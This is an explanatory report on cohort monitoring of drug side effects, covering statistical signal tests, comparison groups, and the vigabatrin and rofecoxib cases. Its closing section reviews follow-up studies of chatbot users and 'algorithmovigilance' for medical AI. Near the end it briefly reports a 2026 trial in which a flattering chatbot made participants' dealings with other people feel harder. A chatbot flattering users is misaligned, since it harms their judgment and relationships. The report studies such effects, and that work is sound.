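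The test also flags events that the drug did not cause. Among patients taking cetirizine, a hay fever tablet, asthma occurred at a rate of 4.2 per 1,000 in the first month and 1.3 per 1,000 a month afterwards. For loratadine, another hay fever tablet, the rates were 5.1 and 1.2. Many people with hay fever also have asthma, and they probably went to the doctor when their allergies were at their worst, so the asthma would have become less frequent whatever they took. About half of the 389 flagged events were not listed side effects, and many of these may have had a similar explanation.

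Results also depend on which patients' time researchers count. At first, the DSRU counted only patients who were still on the drug. But people who stay on a drug for months are mostly those who tolerate it, so the later rate comes from a less susceptible group. The DSRU then switched to counting everyone, including those who had stopped. This keeps the group the same, but if half the patients stop early, a side effect that is steady among people taking the drug will become less frequent across the group in later months, and the test may flag it. For antibiotics, which people often take for a week or less, the DSRU compared the first week with the next five.

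Researchers have since developed tests that don't depend on a fixed cut-off at one month. *A signal detection method to detect adverse drug reactions* (Cornelius, Sauzet and Evans, 2012) proposed fitting a curve to the times at which patients had an event. The curve's "shape parameter" equals 1 if the event rate is constant, so the event becomes a signal if the estimate differs significantly from 1. The test needs no comparison group, but it was weak at finding reactions in the middle of the monitoring period.

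Sauzet and Cornelius (2022), in *Generalised weibull model-based approaches to detect non-constant hazard*, tried two improvements on simulated cohorts. One runs the original test twice, on the whole period and on its first half. The other fits a more flexible curve. These are the shares of simulated cohorts in which each test found the harm when the drug had caused about 50 reactions:

| When the reactions occurred | Original test run twice | Flexible curve |
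|---|---|---|
| First quarter of monitoring | 32% | 79% |
| Middle | 61% | 58% |
| Third quarter | 63% | 5% |

Neither test is good enough alone, so Sauzet and Cornelius recommended using both. They applied both tests to the records of 19,817 British women on bisphosphonates, which treat osteoporosis. The tests correctly flagged headache and muscle or bone pain, but also flagged one event with no known link to the drugs. *The BPgWSP test* (2024) describes a Bayesian version, which lets researchers include prior expectations. All these tests treat a constant rate of events as normal background, so they miss harms that occur at a constant rate.

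### Reviewing the cases

When a statistical test flags an event, researchers have reason to read the forms, and they can start with why patients stopped the drug. If 60 patients had headaches and two stopped because of them, while 20 had a rash and 15 stopped, the rash is more urgent. But a doctor or patient who gives an event as the reason for stopping usually suspects the drug already. Nobody would stop a blood-pressure tablet because of a broken leg, so reasons for stopping are little help in finding the unsuspected harms that event monitoring is meant to detect.

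The outcome of stopping and then restarting the drug is often more informative, and a "certain" rating normally depends on it. The World Health Organization advises restarting only one medicine at a time, since otherwise nobody can tell which was responsible, and warns that restarting is not always safe.

Some of the most serious events can't be judged this way. Whether a patient recovers from a heart attack usually has nothing to do with stopping a drug. Death is irreversible, so under the WHO's rules reviewers can rate its link to the drug no higher than "possible". They should still take a group of unexpected deaths seriously. A severe allergic reaction immediately after an injection can be rated "certain" without a second injection to confirm the link.

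Case review can rule out many coincidences, such as events that began before treatment. But, as with the headaches and vomiting in the malaria studies, it can't show that a drug has made an ordinary illness more common.

### New Zealand's combined procedure

New Zealand's programme used both clinical review and statistics. David Coulter described the approach in the WHO handbook, using the programme's coding sheets and event lists as examples. If the regular review of sorted events reveals a suspicious group, staff check reference books, look for similar cases with related drugs, and ask other countries and the manufacturer what they have seen.

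They then use the cohort to test the suspicion. With survival analysis, which studies how long events take to happen, they can see whether the cases cluster at a particular time after the first dose. They also check whether patients who had the event took higher doses than the others, or differed from them in age or sex. Such a pattern suggests a link to the medicine, provided that nothing else explains it. For example, sicker patients may be given higher doses.

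If the cohort data lack the necessary detail, staff can collect it from some of the patients. For example, if they suspect that poor kidney function makes a reaction more likely, they can test kidney function in patients who had the reaction and in similar patients who didn't, rather than in all 10,000.

Coulter thought careful clinical review would find most signals sooner than automated methods. He was probably right about distinctive events in a cohort small enough for a clinician to read through. But a reviewer who judges cases one by one may classify each of several broken legs as "unlikely" to be caused by the drug. The World Health Organization therefore tells reviewers to check the "unlikely" events regularly for patterns.

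### Using patients as their own comparison

Researchers can also estimate what would have happened anyway by looking at the same people when they were not taking the drug. The DSRU originally compared rates during treatment with rates after patients had stopped. This worked well for some striking reactions, such as skin sensitivity to light in patients taking the arthritis drug benoxaprofen. The rate was 109 per 1,000 patient-years during treatment and 2 afterwards.

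The unit gave up this comparison for two reasons. Patients who have finished treatment see their doctors less often, so doctors record fewer events of every kind. Also, patients who never stop treatment have no "after" period, and they are the least likely to have had side effects.

A before-and-after study, like the M-PEM study of rimonabant, compares events in the months before the first dose with events in the months after it. This design especially suits a new version of an existing product. Each patient's sex, genes and long-standing illnesses are the same in both periods, so they cannot explain a difference. But patients start a drug for a reason, and that reason can also affect how often events occur. If their illness was getting worse, events may become more frequent after the first dose even if the drug is harmless, while patients who sought help at their worst moment may have fewer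 events afterwards even if the drug is harmful.

The self-controlled case series uses only patients who had the event. Suppose 40 people have a seizure during a year in which each took a drug for three months. If the drug has no effect, about ten of the seizures, a quarter, should fall within those three months. If 25 do, the drug may be causing some of them. The method is cheap because researchers need detailed histories for only those 40 people. In its usual form, it assumes that having the event doesn't affect whether the person takes the drug later, so it doesn't suit fatal events.

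### Comparing one drug's cohort with another's

The DSRU has monitored more than 100 drugs in much the same way, so it can also compare a new drug with earlier ones. It warned in some of its reports that even a threefold difference between apparently similar drugs might reflect the patients' age or sex, their illness, the dose, other treatment, or publicity.

Publicity about a side effect can greatly change how often doctors report it. Enalapril, lisinopril and ramipril are blood-pressure drugs of the same class, and all three can cause a cough. Doctors reported far fewer coughs with enalapril than with the other two, almost certainly because the DSRU studied it before the side effect was well known. Recording every event, whether or not doctors suspected the drug, did not fully prevent their expectations from affecting the data.

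Comparing a drug with other drugs can miss a side effect that most of them share. In one DSRU comparison, headache was a listed side effect of 35 of the 41 drugs. A drug with an average headache rate could easily be causing headaches, because the average comes mostly from drugs that do.

Some researchers use a proportional reporting ratio, which compares the share of a drug's reports that concern one event with the same share for other drugs. The measure was designed for voluntary reports, which don't show how many people took the drug, and it can mislead in a cohort. Suppose 10,000 people take drug A and 10,000 take drug B, and 100 in each group get a rash. Drug A's patients have 10,000 events of all kinds, while drug B's patients are sicker and have 20,000. Rash makes up 1% of the events with drug A and 0.5% with drug B, so the ratio is 2 even though the risk of rash is the same.

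*Prescription-Event Monitoring* (2007) describes a test in which researchers compared ten drugs with 81 others, using ratios based on events and ratios based on patients. The two methods usually flagged the same events, but they agreed less often for three of the ten drugs, which had an unusually large share of patients with few events. For those three, the event-based ratios were systematically higher. Since cohort researchers know how many people took the drug, they are better off comparing rates.

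### The missing comparison group

The main criticism of event monitoring is that most studies have no comparison group of similar patients who started a different treatment at the same time. The methods described so far only partly make up for this, and none can reliably measure a moderate, steady increase in a common illness, which is the kind of harm individual doctors are least able to notice.

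Inman's original plan for PEM in 1981 included a comparison group of people who had newly started an older drug. But in an early study of anti-inflammatory drugs, the DSRU took its comparison patients from everyone using Indocid, an older product, including people who had taken it for years. Long-term users are mostly people whom the drug suits, so an old drug studied this way tends to look safer than a new one. The difficulties with these early studies seem to have led the unit to give up comparison groups, which was a pity, because the fault lay in how it had chosen the patients.

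A proper comparison group would still not settle everything, because doctors choose who gets a new drug. Suppose a new painkiller and an old one are equally likely to cause stomach bleeding. With either drug, 4% of patients who have had an ulcer will bleed within a year, compared with 0.5% of other patients. Doctors hope the new drug is gentler, so 40% of the people they give it to have had an ulcer, compared with 10% of those on the old drug. The overall rates of bleeding are then:

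New drug: 0.40 × 4% + 0.60 × 0.5% = 1.9%

Old drug: 0.10 × 4% + 0.90 × 0.5% = 0.85%

The new drug looks more than twice as dangerous only because doctors prescribed it selectively. If they had instead reserved it for their healthier patients, it would have looked safer than it was.

M-PEM can correct this error if its questionnaire asks about earlier ulcers and researchers have similar information on the old drug. They can then compare the two drugs separately among patients who have had ulcers and among those who haven't, and the difference disappears.

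Extra baseline data cannot correct for anything the doctor knew but didn't write down, such as an impression that a patient was frail. They also cannot help if every patient on the new drug has had an ulcer and nobody on the old drug has, because there are no similar patients to compare. If everyone in the cohort takes the drug, even the most detailed questionnaire provides no direct evidence of what would have happened to the same people on another treatment over the same months.

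In its malaria programmes, the World Health Organization preferred to use each patient's week before treatment as the comparison, rather than strict controls. For strict controls, health workers would have had to select matching patients in advance, so the study would no longer have shown ordinary care.

### Japan's concurrent comparison

Japanese researchers revived Inman's original idea. *Prescription-event monitoring in Japan (J-PEM)* (2002) describes a version that finds patients through individual pharmacies and follows a concurrent control group. The researchers send one questionnaire to the pharmacist and another to the doctor. Pharmacists in Japan keep a record for each patient that includes medicines obtained elsewhere, which helps them identify people starting an older drug for the first time.

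The researchers first list events that someone suspected were reactions to the drug or gave as a reason for stopping it. They also compare the crude rates of other events in the two groups. If a difference is statistically significant, they use regression to adjust for differences between the patients, or carry out a follow-up study. Because both groups are treated in the same period, a newspaper scare or a bad flu season is less likely to distort the comparison than if they were treated years apart. Selective prescribing can still distort it.

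The design also had practical weaknesses. In the mid-1990s, independent pharmacies dispensed only a fifth to a quarter of the medicines prescribed to Japanese outpatients, so their customers might not have been typical. Patients could also change hospitals without telling their previous doctor, which made them hard to follow.

The Japanese scheme showed how event monitoring could include a comparison group, but it did not quickly become a large national programme. In 2002 its researchers still needed many more studies to judge whether their standard dictionary of medical terms was suitable for finding signals, and in 2011 the DSRU still described the Japanese work as pilot studies. Japanese pharmacists have since taken part in similar comparisons. In late 2020 they identified new and existing users of two nerve pain drugs, mirogabalin and pregabalin, and used web questionnaires to report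 what happened to them.

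## What have these cohorts found that voluntary reports missed, and what did they miss?

The DSRU could directly compare event monitoring with voluntary reporting because it asked GPs on the green form which events they had also reported to the regulator. In *Underreporting of suspected adverse drug reactions to newly marketed (“black triangle”) drugs*, Martin, Kapoor and colleagues (1998) examined the forms for ten new medicines, including the painkiller tramadol and the antidepressant venlafaxine. A black triangle on a medicine's literature means British doctors are asked to report every suspected reaction to it, however minor.

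GPs marked 3,045 events in 2,034 patients as suspected reactions. They said they had sent Yellow Cards for 275 of these events (9%).

| Suspected reaction | Noted on green forms | Also reported to the regulator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious, not in the product information | 81 | 26 | 32.1% |
| Serious, already listed | 64 | 7 | 10.9% |
| Minor, already listed | 1,443 | 94 | 6.5% |
| All, including minor unlisted and unclassified | 3,045 | 275 | 9.0% |

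GPs were about three times as likely to report a new serious reaction as one already listed. Among listed reactions, severity made much less difference. Voluntary reporting therefore misses fewer discoveries than the 9% reporting rate suggests. If GPs suspected 20 cases of a serious new reaction, the regulator would receive about six reports, which could well be enough to start an investigation.

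The 9% figure depends on GPs remembering and ticking what they had reported. But GPs who return green forms are probably at least as willing as others to send Yellow Cards, so the share reported among all GPs may be lower. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* gives a later British estimate of 10% for serious reactions and 2–4% for others.

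Martin and colleagues counted only reactions that a doctor suspected. They would have left out a broken leg that a GP recorded without attributing it to the drug, so their comparison does not measure how many reactions doctors fail to suspect.

De Alwis, Abeysinghe and colleagues (2014), in *A cohort event monitoring to determine the adverse events following administration*, followed 9,798 people in Sri Lanka for about two weeks after they received an inactivated vaccine against Japanese encephalitis. They recorded adverse events at several times the rate in the national surveillance system. Some of the difference must be ordinary illness, which a cohort records and a voluntary scheme mostly leaves out. Without an unvaccinated group, the study could not show how much was ordinary illness and how much was vaccine reactions that had gone unreported.

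Cohorts sometimes show a pattern of reactions similar to the one in voluntary reports, as Lareb found when it followed 1,507 people after a seasonal flu vaccination.

### Cough and tunnel vision

The English cohorts are often linked with two harms, cough from ACE inhibitors (the class of blood-pressure drugs that includes enalapril) and loss of vision from the epilepsy drug vigabatrin. The first warning of each appears to have come from elsewhere.

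NEJM Clinician (1987), a digest of research for doctors, still described the link between ACE inhibitors and cough as debated. It summarised a report on 33 patients who coughed while taking captopril and 26 who coughed while taking enalapril. The cough was bad enough that 76% of the captopril patients and 88% of the enalapril patients stopped the drug, and it went away in everyone who stopped. Doctors had gathered this evidence from individual patients.

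A 1996 study of PEM data by Kubota, Inman and colleagues described cough in its title as "an adverse drug reaction unrecognised for several years" (the paper is listed in Pneumotox, a database of lung reactions to drugs). GPs had recorded relatively few coughs in the DSRU's enalapril study, although event monitoring should have suited cough well, since it is common, starts during treatment, and is easily mistaken for a cold. A form that accepts any event is little help if doctors think the event too trivial to write down.

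Vigabatrin's harm was slower to appear and more serious. Regulators first approved the drug in 1989. In January 1997, *Severe persistent visual field constriction associated with vigabatrin* (Eke, Talbot and Lawden, 1997) described three patients whose field of vision had narrowed. They had noticed the problem 28 to 38 months after starting the drug, and none of them recovered. At the time, the British regulator had nine reports of such defects, including these three. The manufacturer had 28 reports from an estimated 140,000 patients worldwide, or one per 5,000 patients.

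The DSRU had already followed 10,177 vigabatrin patients, but for only six months, and had found visual field defects in 0.4 per 1,000, or about four patients. After the case reports, the unit sent new questionnaires to the GPs of the 7,228 patients who had taken the drug for at least six months. *Interim report on the incidence of visual field defects in patients* (Wilton, 1999) reports that GPs returned 94% of them, although only three-quarters of those returned contained clinical data. Among the surviving patients, staff identified 77 possible cases and asked eye specialists about them. By the time of the report, the specialists had confirmed 12 with formal tests, and ten were probably or possibly due to the drug. The rate had risen fivefold, to 2.0 per 1,000.

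The new rate was still far too low. Another follow-up study found narrowed visual fields in 13 of 32 patients, or about 40%. That group was small and may not have been typical, but even a true rate of 25% would be more than 100 times the interim PEM figure. If specialists had confirmed all 77 possible cases, the PEM rate would still have been only about 1.5%. GPs could not record defects that neither they nor their patients knew about. Patients can lose the edges of their vision without noticing, and Eke and colleagues were already finding abnormalities when they tested people who had no symptoms.

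In October 1999 the manufacturer of vigabatrin wrote to neurologists, paediatricians, GPs and eye specialists in New Zealand. Medsafe had helped to finalise the letters. It advised doctors to refer patients with visual symptoms to an eye specialist or optometrist. If tests found a defect, doctors were to weigh the drug's benefit against the risk of further visual loss.

Although this was not its main purpose, the cohort let the DSRU ask about a newly suspected harm years later without having to find the patients again, because the DSRU had kept a list of users. The regulator's voluntary reports came with no such list.

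### New Zealand's 153 signals

New Zealand's programme has a stronger claim to have been first. Coulter (2000), in *The New Zealand Intensive Medicines Monitoring Programme in pro-active safety surveillance*, reviewed ten years of its signals to see how early it had reported them to the regulator. Staff had recorded 153 signals from 11 medicines and notified the regulator of 132 (86%) before anything on the subject appeared in the medical literature. The average cohort had 10,964 patients, and the average study lasted 58 months.

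This is good evidence that staff noticed possible problems early, but noticing a problem before it is published is fairly easy. A case report can take months to appear, and a regulator or manufacturer elsewhere may already have had voluntary reports of the same problem. New Zealand's cohorts also included voluntary reports, so not all of the 132 signals are ones that voluntary reporting would have missed. A count of early warnings is also hard to judge without knowing how many turned out to be right. Coulter, who carried out the review, had also run the programme.

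### The COX-2 painkillers

Event monitoring has the most trouble detecting a moderate increase in a common illness, and rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, caused one. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, European and American regulators approved rofecoxib in 1999. The following year, the US regulator received results from a trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller. The first explanation was that naproxen protected the heart. The label carried a warning from April 2002. In September 2004, a trial against placebo found more heart attacks and strokes after 18 months of treatment, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug, which more than 80 million people had taken.

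The DSRU had started early. Its rofecoxib cohort came from prescriptions dispensed between July and November 1999, within months of the British launch, and GPs received questionnaires about nine months after each patient's first prescription. Layton, Heeley and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of the incidence rates of thromboembolic events reported for patients prescribed rofecoxib and meloxicam*, compared these patients with an earlier cohort on meloxicam, a similar painkiller. Kasliwal, Layton and colleagues (2005), in *A Comparison of Reported Gastrointestinal and Thromboembolic Events Between Rofecoxib and Celecoxib*, later compared the 15,268 rofecoxib patients with 17,458 on celecoxib. A ratio above 1 means a higher rate with rofecoxib:

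| Events caused by clots | Patients affected, rofecoxib / meloxicam | Ratio to meloxicam (95% interval) | Ratio to celecoxib (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 21 / 19 | 1.38 (0.71–2.67) | 1.04 (0.50–2.17) |
| Brain | 74 / 52 | 1.68 (1.15–2.46) | 1.43 (0.86–2.38) |
| Veins | 6 / 20 | 0.29 (0.11–0.78) | 0.36 (0.01–1.34) |

Strokes and similar events were more common with rofecoxib than with meloxicam, a real warning published ten months before rofecoxib was withdrawn. But clots in the veins were less common with rofecoxib, and the two groups had started treatment more than two years apart. Layton and colleagues noted that all these events were rare and advised readers to consider other studies too. There was no clear difference in heart attacks, the main concern from the trial in 2000.

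There were too few heart events to expect one. For two groups of equal size, a standard formula gives the total number of events that researchers need for an 80% chance of detecting a rate ratio r:

events ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²

Detecting a true ratio of 1.4 takes about 280 events, and detecting a ratio of 2 takes about 65. The comparison with meloxicam had 40 heart events among roughly 34,000 patients, so it could easily have missed a doubling. The DSRU would have needed about 240,000 patients to detect a ratio of 1.4.

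The cohorts did better with common complaints. Patients taking rofecoxib had a 21% higher rate of symptoms such as indigestion than those taking celecoxib (95% interval 9% to 36%). Serious stomach complications were rarer, and although their estimated rate was 60% higher with rofecoxib, chance could explain the difference.

New Zealand's programme made the same comparison after the withdrawal, with 32,446 patients on celecoxib and 26,403 on rofecoxib. Staff had completed follow-up for only 19% of the celecoxib patients and 18% of the rofecoxib patients. Among those patients, the age-adjusted rate of clot-related heart and circulatory events with celecoxib was 0.94 times the rate with rofecoxib (95% interval 0.51 to 1.70), so the true rate could have been anywhere from about half that with rofecoxib to 70% higher. The interval also doesn't account for any differences between patients with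 complete follow-up and the rest.

More patients would have narrowed the interval without showing whether either drug was safe, because two equally harmful drugs would also give a ratio near 1. Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol (2001) had already found such a ratio in trial data. Patients had heart attacks at a rate of 0.74% a year on rofecoxib and 0.80% on celecoxib, so the ratio of celecoxib to rofecoxib was 1.08. Both rates were more than 40% above the 0.52% for people on placebo in a separate set of trials. Those placebo patients may have been healthier, so the comparison did not prove that the drugs were dangerous.

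The English study also stopped after nine months, while the excess in the decisive trial appeared only after 18. A second questionnaire, like the one for vigabatrin, might have caught later events, but it would not have solved the problem of numbers.

Electronic records might have revealed rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, searched British GP records from 1999 to 2004 and compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. Current users had an 18% higher risk than past users, and the increase became statistically significant with three years of data, up to May 2002. The researchers could detect a risk after two years when they compared patients' use of the drug just before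 the event with their own earlier use.

The two-year result needs some caution because use of a new drug tends to rise over time. Every patient in the study had started rofecoxib before the event, so the earlier periods would contain less use even if the drug were harmless. The three-year result is more reliable, but it would have come a month after the label gained its warning. The researchers also knew in 2026 which drug and which illnesses to examine. Even so, they had far more events than the DSRU, from the same kind of doctor, and nobody had to fill in a form.

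### What the cohorts usually produce

Most of these studies discover nothing new. *Intensive Monitoring Studies for Assessing Medicines* summarizes 69 studies, and only about half a dozen of the summaries mention possible new reactions. These reactions include depression in children taking risperidone, suicidal thoughts with the nerve-pain drug pregabalin, and tinnitus after a flu vaccine in Ghana.

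That is hard to reconcile with New Zealand's 14 signals per medicine. The difference is probably partly because Coulter counted every suspicion that staff recorded, while a summary in a review gives only a study's main conclusions. Many of the later studies were also designed to answer a specific question about a known risk, which makes an unexpected finding less likely.

Reassuring results are more typical. DSRU researchers followed 12,367 people on the allergy drug levocetirizine and 11,828 on desloratadine, and found no previously unrecognised reactions to either. Among 16,129 men taking tadalafil for erectile dysfunction, deaths from heart disease were about as common as among men in general. That comparison may make the drug look safer than it is, because men who are prescribed tadalafil may be healthier than average, since doctors have reason to avoid giving it to some heart patients.

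Among the 10,011 patients in the rimonabant study, depressive episodes were no more frequent during treatment than before it. Yet some patients stopped the drug early because of psychiatric events. A small group could have reacted badly without raising the overall rate.

Cohorts are better than voluntary reports at measuring how often people have a known or embarrassing side effect. In a New Zealand study of 606 patients on antipsychotics, about 21% of those on clozapine wet the bed, compared with around 10% on similar drugs. Few patients would mention this to a doctor who didn't ask.

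Researchers also learned how doctors used the medicines. Only 20.9% of 3,073 patients on a testosterone product received it as officially recommended. In a study of 551 patients on fentanyl, a strong opioid, 26% had at least one risk factor for dependence before they started, and 8% showed behaviour that suggested misuse. Findings like these can justify better advice to doctors even if the drug has no unexpected effects.

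The reviewers gave the studies an average quality score of 9.7 out of 13, with modified PEM highest at 10.5. These scores are generous, because a study could do well without a comparison group. The reviewers had cut the original checklist from 27 items to 13, partly because most of the studies followed a single group.

### Whether the results justify the cost

Collecting new information from thousands of doctors or patients costs more than searching existing records, and funders have sometimes stopped paying. New Zealand's programme closed in 2013 because its funding ended, according to the review. The Japanese scheme also seems to have stopped, since the reviewers found no studies from it published between 2006 and 2016.

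A new cohort of 10,000 patients for every new medicine is hard to justify in a country with good electronic records. Voluntary reports are better at detecting very rare, striking reactions, and studies of electronic records can include enough heart attacks to measure a moderate increase in risk. A cohort that finds nothing new after several years mostly confirms what doctors already assumed, and it doesn't rule out the rarest harms or those slowest to appear.

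The case for these cohorts is much stronger where the records don't exist, as in the malaria programmes, or don't contain the answer. Billing databases would not have shown how many people on clozapine wet the bed, for example, but a study of that question needed only 606 patients. Researchers can often answer questions about symptoms or misuse with a few hundred or a few thousand people, at a fraction of the cost of a standard cohort.

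The vigabatrin case suggests another way to save money. Keeping a list of a medicine's early users, with permission to contact their doctors, costs much less than questioning all of them repeatedly. Researchers could send a short questionnaire first and a detailed one only if someone later gives them a reason to, such as an eye specialist who reports three unexplained cases.

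## What follow-up of AI users exists now?

Nobody appears to have proposed prescription-event monitoring or cohort event monitoring for AI by name, but parts of the method are in use. OpenAI has surveyed users it picked from its own records, academic and government researchers have followed chatbot users for up to a year, and hospitals check how medical AI tools perform after installation. But nobody in this work listed people as they started using a product on the market and then asked about everything that happened to them.

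### OpenAI's survey and trial

The closest thing to PEM so far is probably a survey of ChatGPT users that OpenAI ran in November 2024. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey, which covered two groups of people who used Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for talking to the chatbot aloud. One group had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day, and the other was a random sample of its users. A pop-up invited both groups to answer 11 questions, and OpenAI received 4,076 responses. It linked each response to the person's internal user identifier, so it could compare people's answers with their use of the product.

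Like the DSRU, OpenAI used existing records to decide whom to ask. But it chose one group for heavy use and the other at random, regardless of when they had started using ChatGPT, and it surveyed them only once. Most of the questions were about how people saw ChatGPT, such as whether they considered it a friend, rather than what had happened to them. The pop-up appeared only on the website, so people who used ChatGPT only on a phone would have missed it, although the voice feature had at first been available only on mobile devices.

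OpenAI also followed about 6,000 of the heavy users over three months, using software that checked their voice conversations for emotional content, such as affection or requests for support. This content became less common or stayed about the same for most users, but became more common for a small group. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in those people's lives had caused the increase. A short questionnaire to that group might have helped them find out, much as the DSRU writes back to doctors about selected events.

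For a second study, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 (39%) finished. Each participant received a ChatGPT account and had to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice versions, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and compulsive use.

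In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues found that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the trial lonelier, less sociable and more dependent on it than those who used it less. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes, so those who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked more. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks, but because everyone had a chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays or the time of year as the cause.

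About 47% of participants already used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, but about 70% had never used a voice version. The trial was therefore fairly close to an inception cohort for most people assigned to a voice. However, the researchers first measured dependence and compulsive use at the end of week one, so they had no baseline for any change in the first few days.

OpenAI supplied the accounts, and its staff co-wrote both papers. The two organisations registered the trial's research questions in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards. But no outside team could repeat the survey of heavy users unless OpenAI agreed to identify them.

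### Trials with other chatbots

Researchers can avoid depending on an AI company by running a model themselves. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal calculations of Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download, to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each. Participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions again a month later.

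At first, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The sadness people felt when their conversations ended also grew over time, and it grew faster with the warmer versions. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve participants' psychological or social health. A survey taken only after the first conversation would have given too favourable an impression of the warmer versions.

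The participants were all new to these versions, but a third had used some kind of AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year. That experience may affect the results. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), 110 people who already used AI companions talked to a new, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. Their views of their own companions strongly predicted their views of the new chatbot. Researchers who enrol experienced users may therefore be measuring attitudes brought from another product.

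Two other trials had the kind of comparison group that the ChatGPT trial lacked. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), for 21 days, some participants talked to Replika, a companion app, while others played word games. The surveys had space for additional comments, where participants could have mentioned an unexpected harm. The researchers collected Replika conversations only from participants who agreed at the end to share them.

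For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about questionable personal decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The flattering chatbot made dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding. The group without a chatbot completed only the first and last surveys, so differences between that group and the others could partly come from taking part in the 12 sessions. Comparing the flattering chatbot with the neutral one avoids this problem.

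The researchers also asked what participants had done because of the advice. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), Luettgau and colleagues had already found in 2025 that people reported following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. Following advice is closer to an event than a loneliness score is, but to find harm, researchers would also need to ask what happened as a result.

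### Following users for a year

Harms that take months to develop would not appear in a trial of three or four weeks. Two studies published in 2026 followed people for about a year.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people chat with fictional characters and other personas. About a year later, 439 of them (37%) answered again. Only people who had used the service for more than a month could join, and half had used it for more than a year. The study therefore missed anyone who quit within a month, perhaps after a bad experience.

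The response rate looks low mainly because the researchers recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 59.5% of the participants were no longer active there by the second survey. The researchers had collected no identifying details, to keep participants anonymous, so they could not contact these people any other way. About 92% of the roughly 478 people who were still active answered.

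Heavier users and people with higher well-being at the start were less likely to return. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this but could not rule out remaining bias.

People who stayed closely involved with chatbots had lower well-being at the second survey, and spending less time with other people in person seemed to explain most of the link. The effects were small. Each standard deviation of early involvement went with a difference of 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations in later well-being through continued involvement. The researchers measured time with other people only at the second survey, so they could not tell which change came first. Someone who lost touch with friends for unrelated reasons might become unhappy and talk to chatbots more.

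The researchers held the survey data independently of Character.AI. But they had no information about changes to the company's models or moderation rules during the study, so they could not tell whether people were answering about the same product a year later.

The other study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people answered at least one of four surveys, and 979 answered all four. The surveys covered participants' social use of chatbots over the previous four months and how emotionally isolated they felt. A panel like this could include people who start using chatbots between surveys. Their earlier answers would show how they felt before first use, which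 researchers can't measure if they recruit only existing users.

| Study | Length | Joined | Finished | Enrolled at first use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and MIT trial | 28 days | 2,539 | 39% | Mostly for voice, often not for text |
| Oxford and UK AI Security Institute trial | 4 weeks | 2,028 | 89% | Yes, for the research model |
| Companion users with a new chatbot | 4 weeks | 110 | 76% | Yes for the new chatbot, no for their own companions |
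| Character.AI survey | About 12 months | 1,182 | 37% | No |
| Four-country survey | 12 months | 2,149 | 46% | No |

In all five studies, the researchers mainly measured outcomes they had chosen in advance, such as loneliness, attachment or well-being. If a chatbot gives someone wrong tax advice that leads to a fine, their loneliness score may not change, and a survey about companionship would give them no reason to mention the fine.

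### Algorithmovigilance in health care

People who work on medical AI have borrowed more openly from drug safety. In 2021 Embi proposed the word "algorithmovigilance" for monitoring the adverse effects of algorithms in health care. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) describes five practices that could transfer from medicines: evaluation after approval, reports of individual cases, standard terms for data, investigation of causes, and publication of known harms.

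The five do not include enrolled follow-up. Evaluation after approval is the closest, because Balendran and colleagues wanted hospitals to look at how a system affects staff and patients, and to test it on data from other places and times.

The omission leaves a gap in their plan for every system to come with a table of known adverse events, arranged by seriousness and frequency, much like the information that comes with a medicine. Case reports, like Yellow Cards, can't supply those frequencies, even if a hospital knows how many patients' scans a system has read.

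Causes are easier to investigate with AI than with medicines. Giving a patient a suspect drug again can be dangerous, but engineers can run the same scan through a system repeatedly and remove components one at a time to find the source of an error. These tests can explain why the system made a mistake, but someone still has to find out what happened afterwards to learn whether it harmed the patient.

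Rerunning a case is also less reliable with generative AI, which can give different outputs for the same input. Participants discussed this problem, among others, at a February 2026 workshop held by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain. MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* describes surveillance after launch as combining incident reports, performance monitoring, user feedback, clinical follow-up and corrective action. The clinical follow-up could be a cohort study, though the report doesn't call for one. The report records the discussion and is not MHRA policy.

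Participants agreed that manufacturers should design their surveillance and decide which signals to watch before launch. Early design would also help a cohort study, because researchers can't enrol people at first use if they start planning afterwards. But a list of signals chosen in advance will leave out harms nobody predicted.

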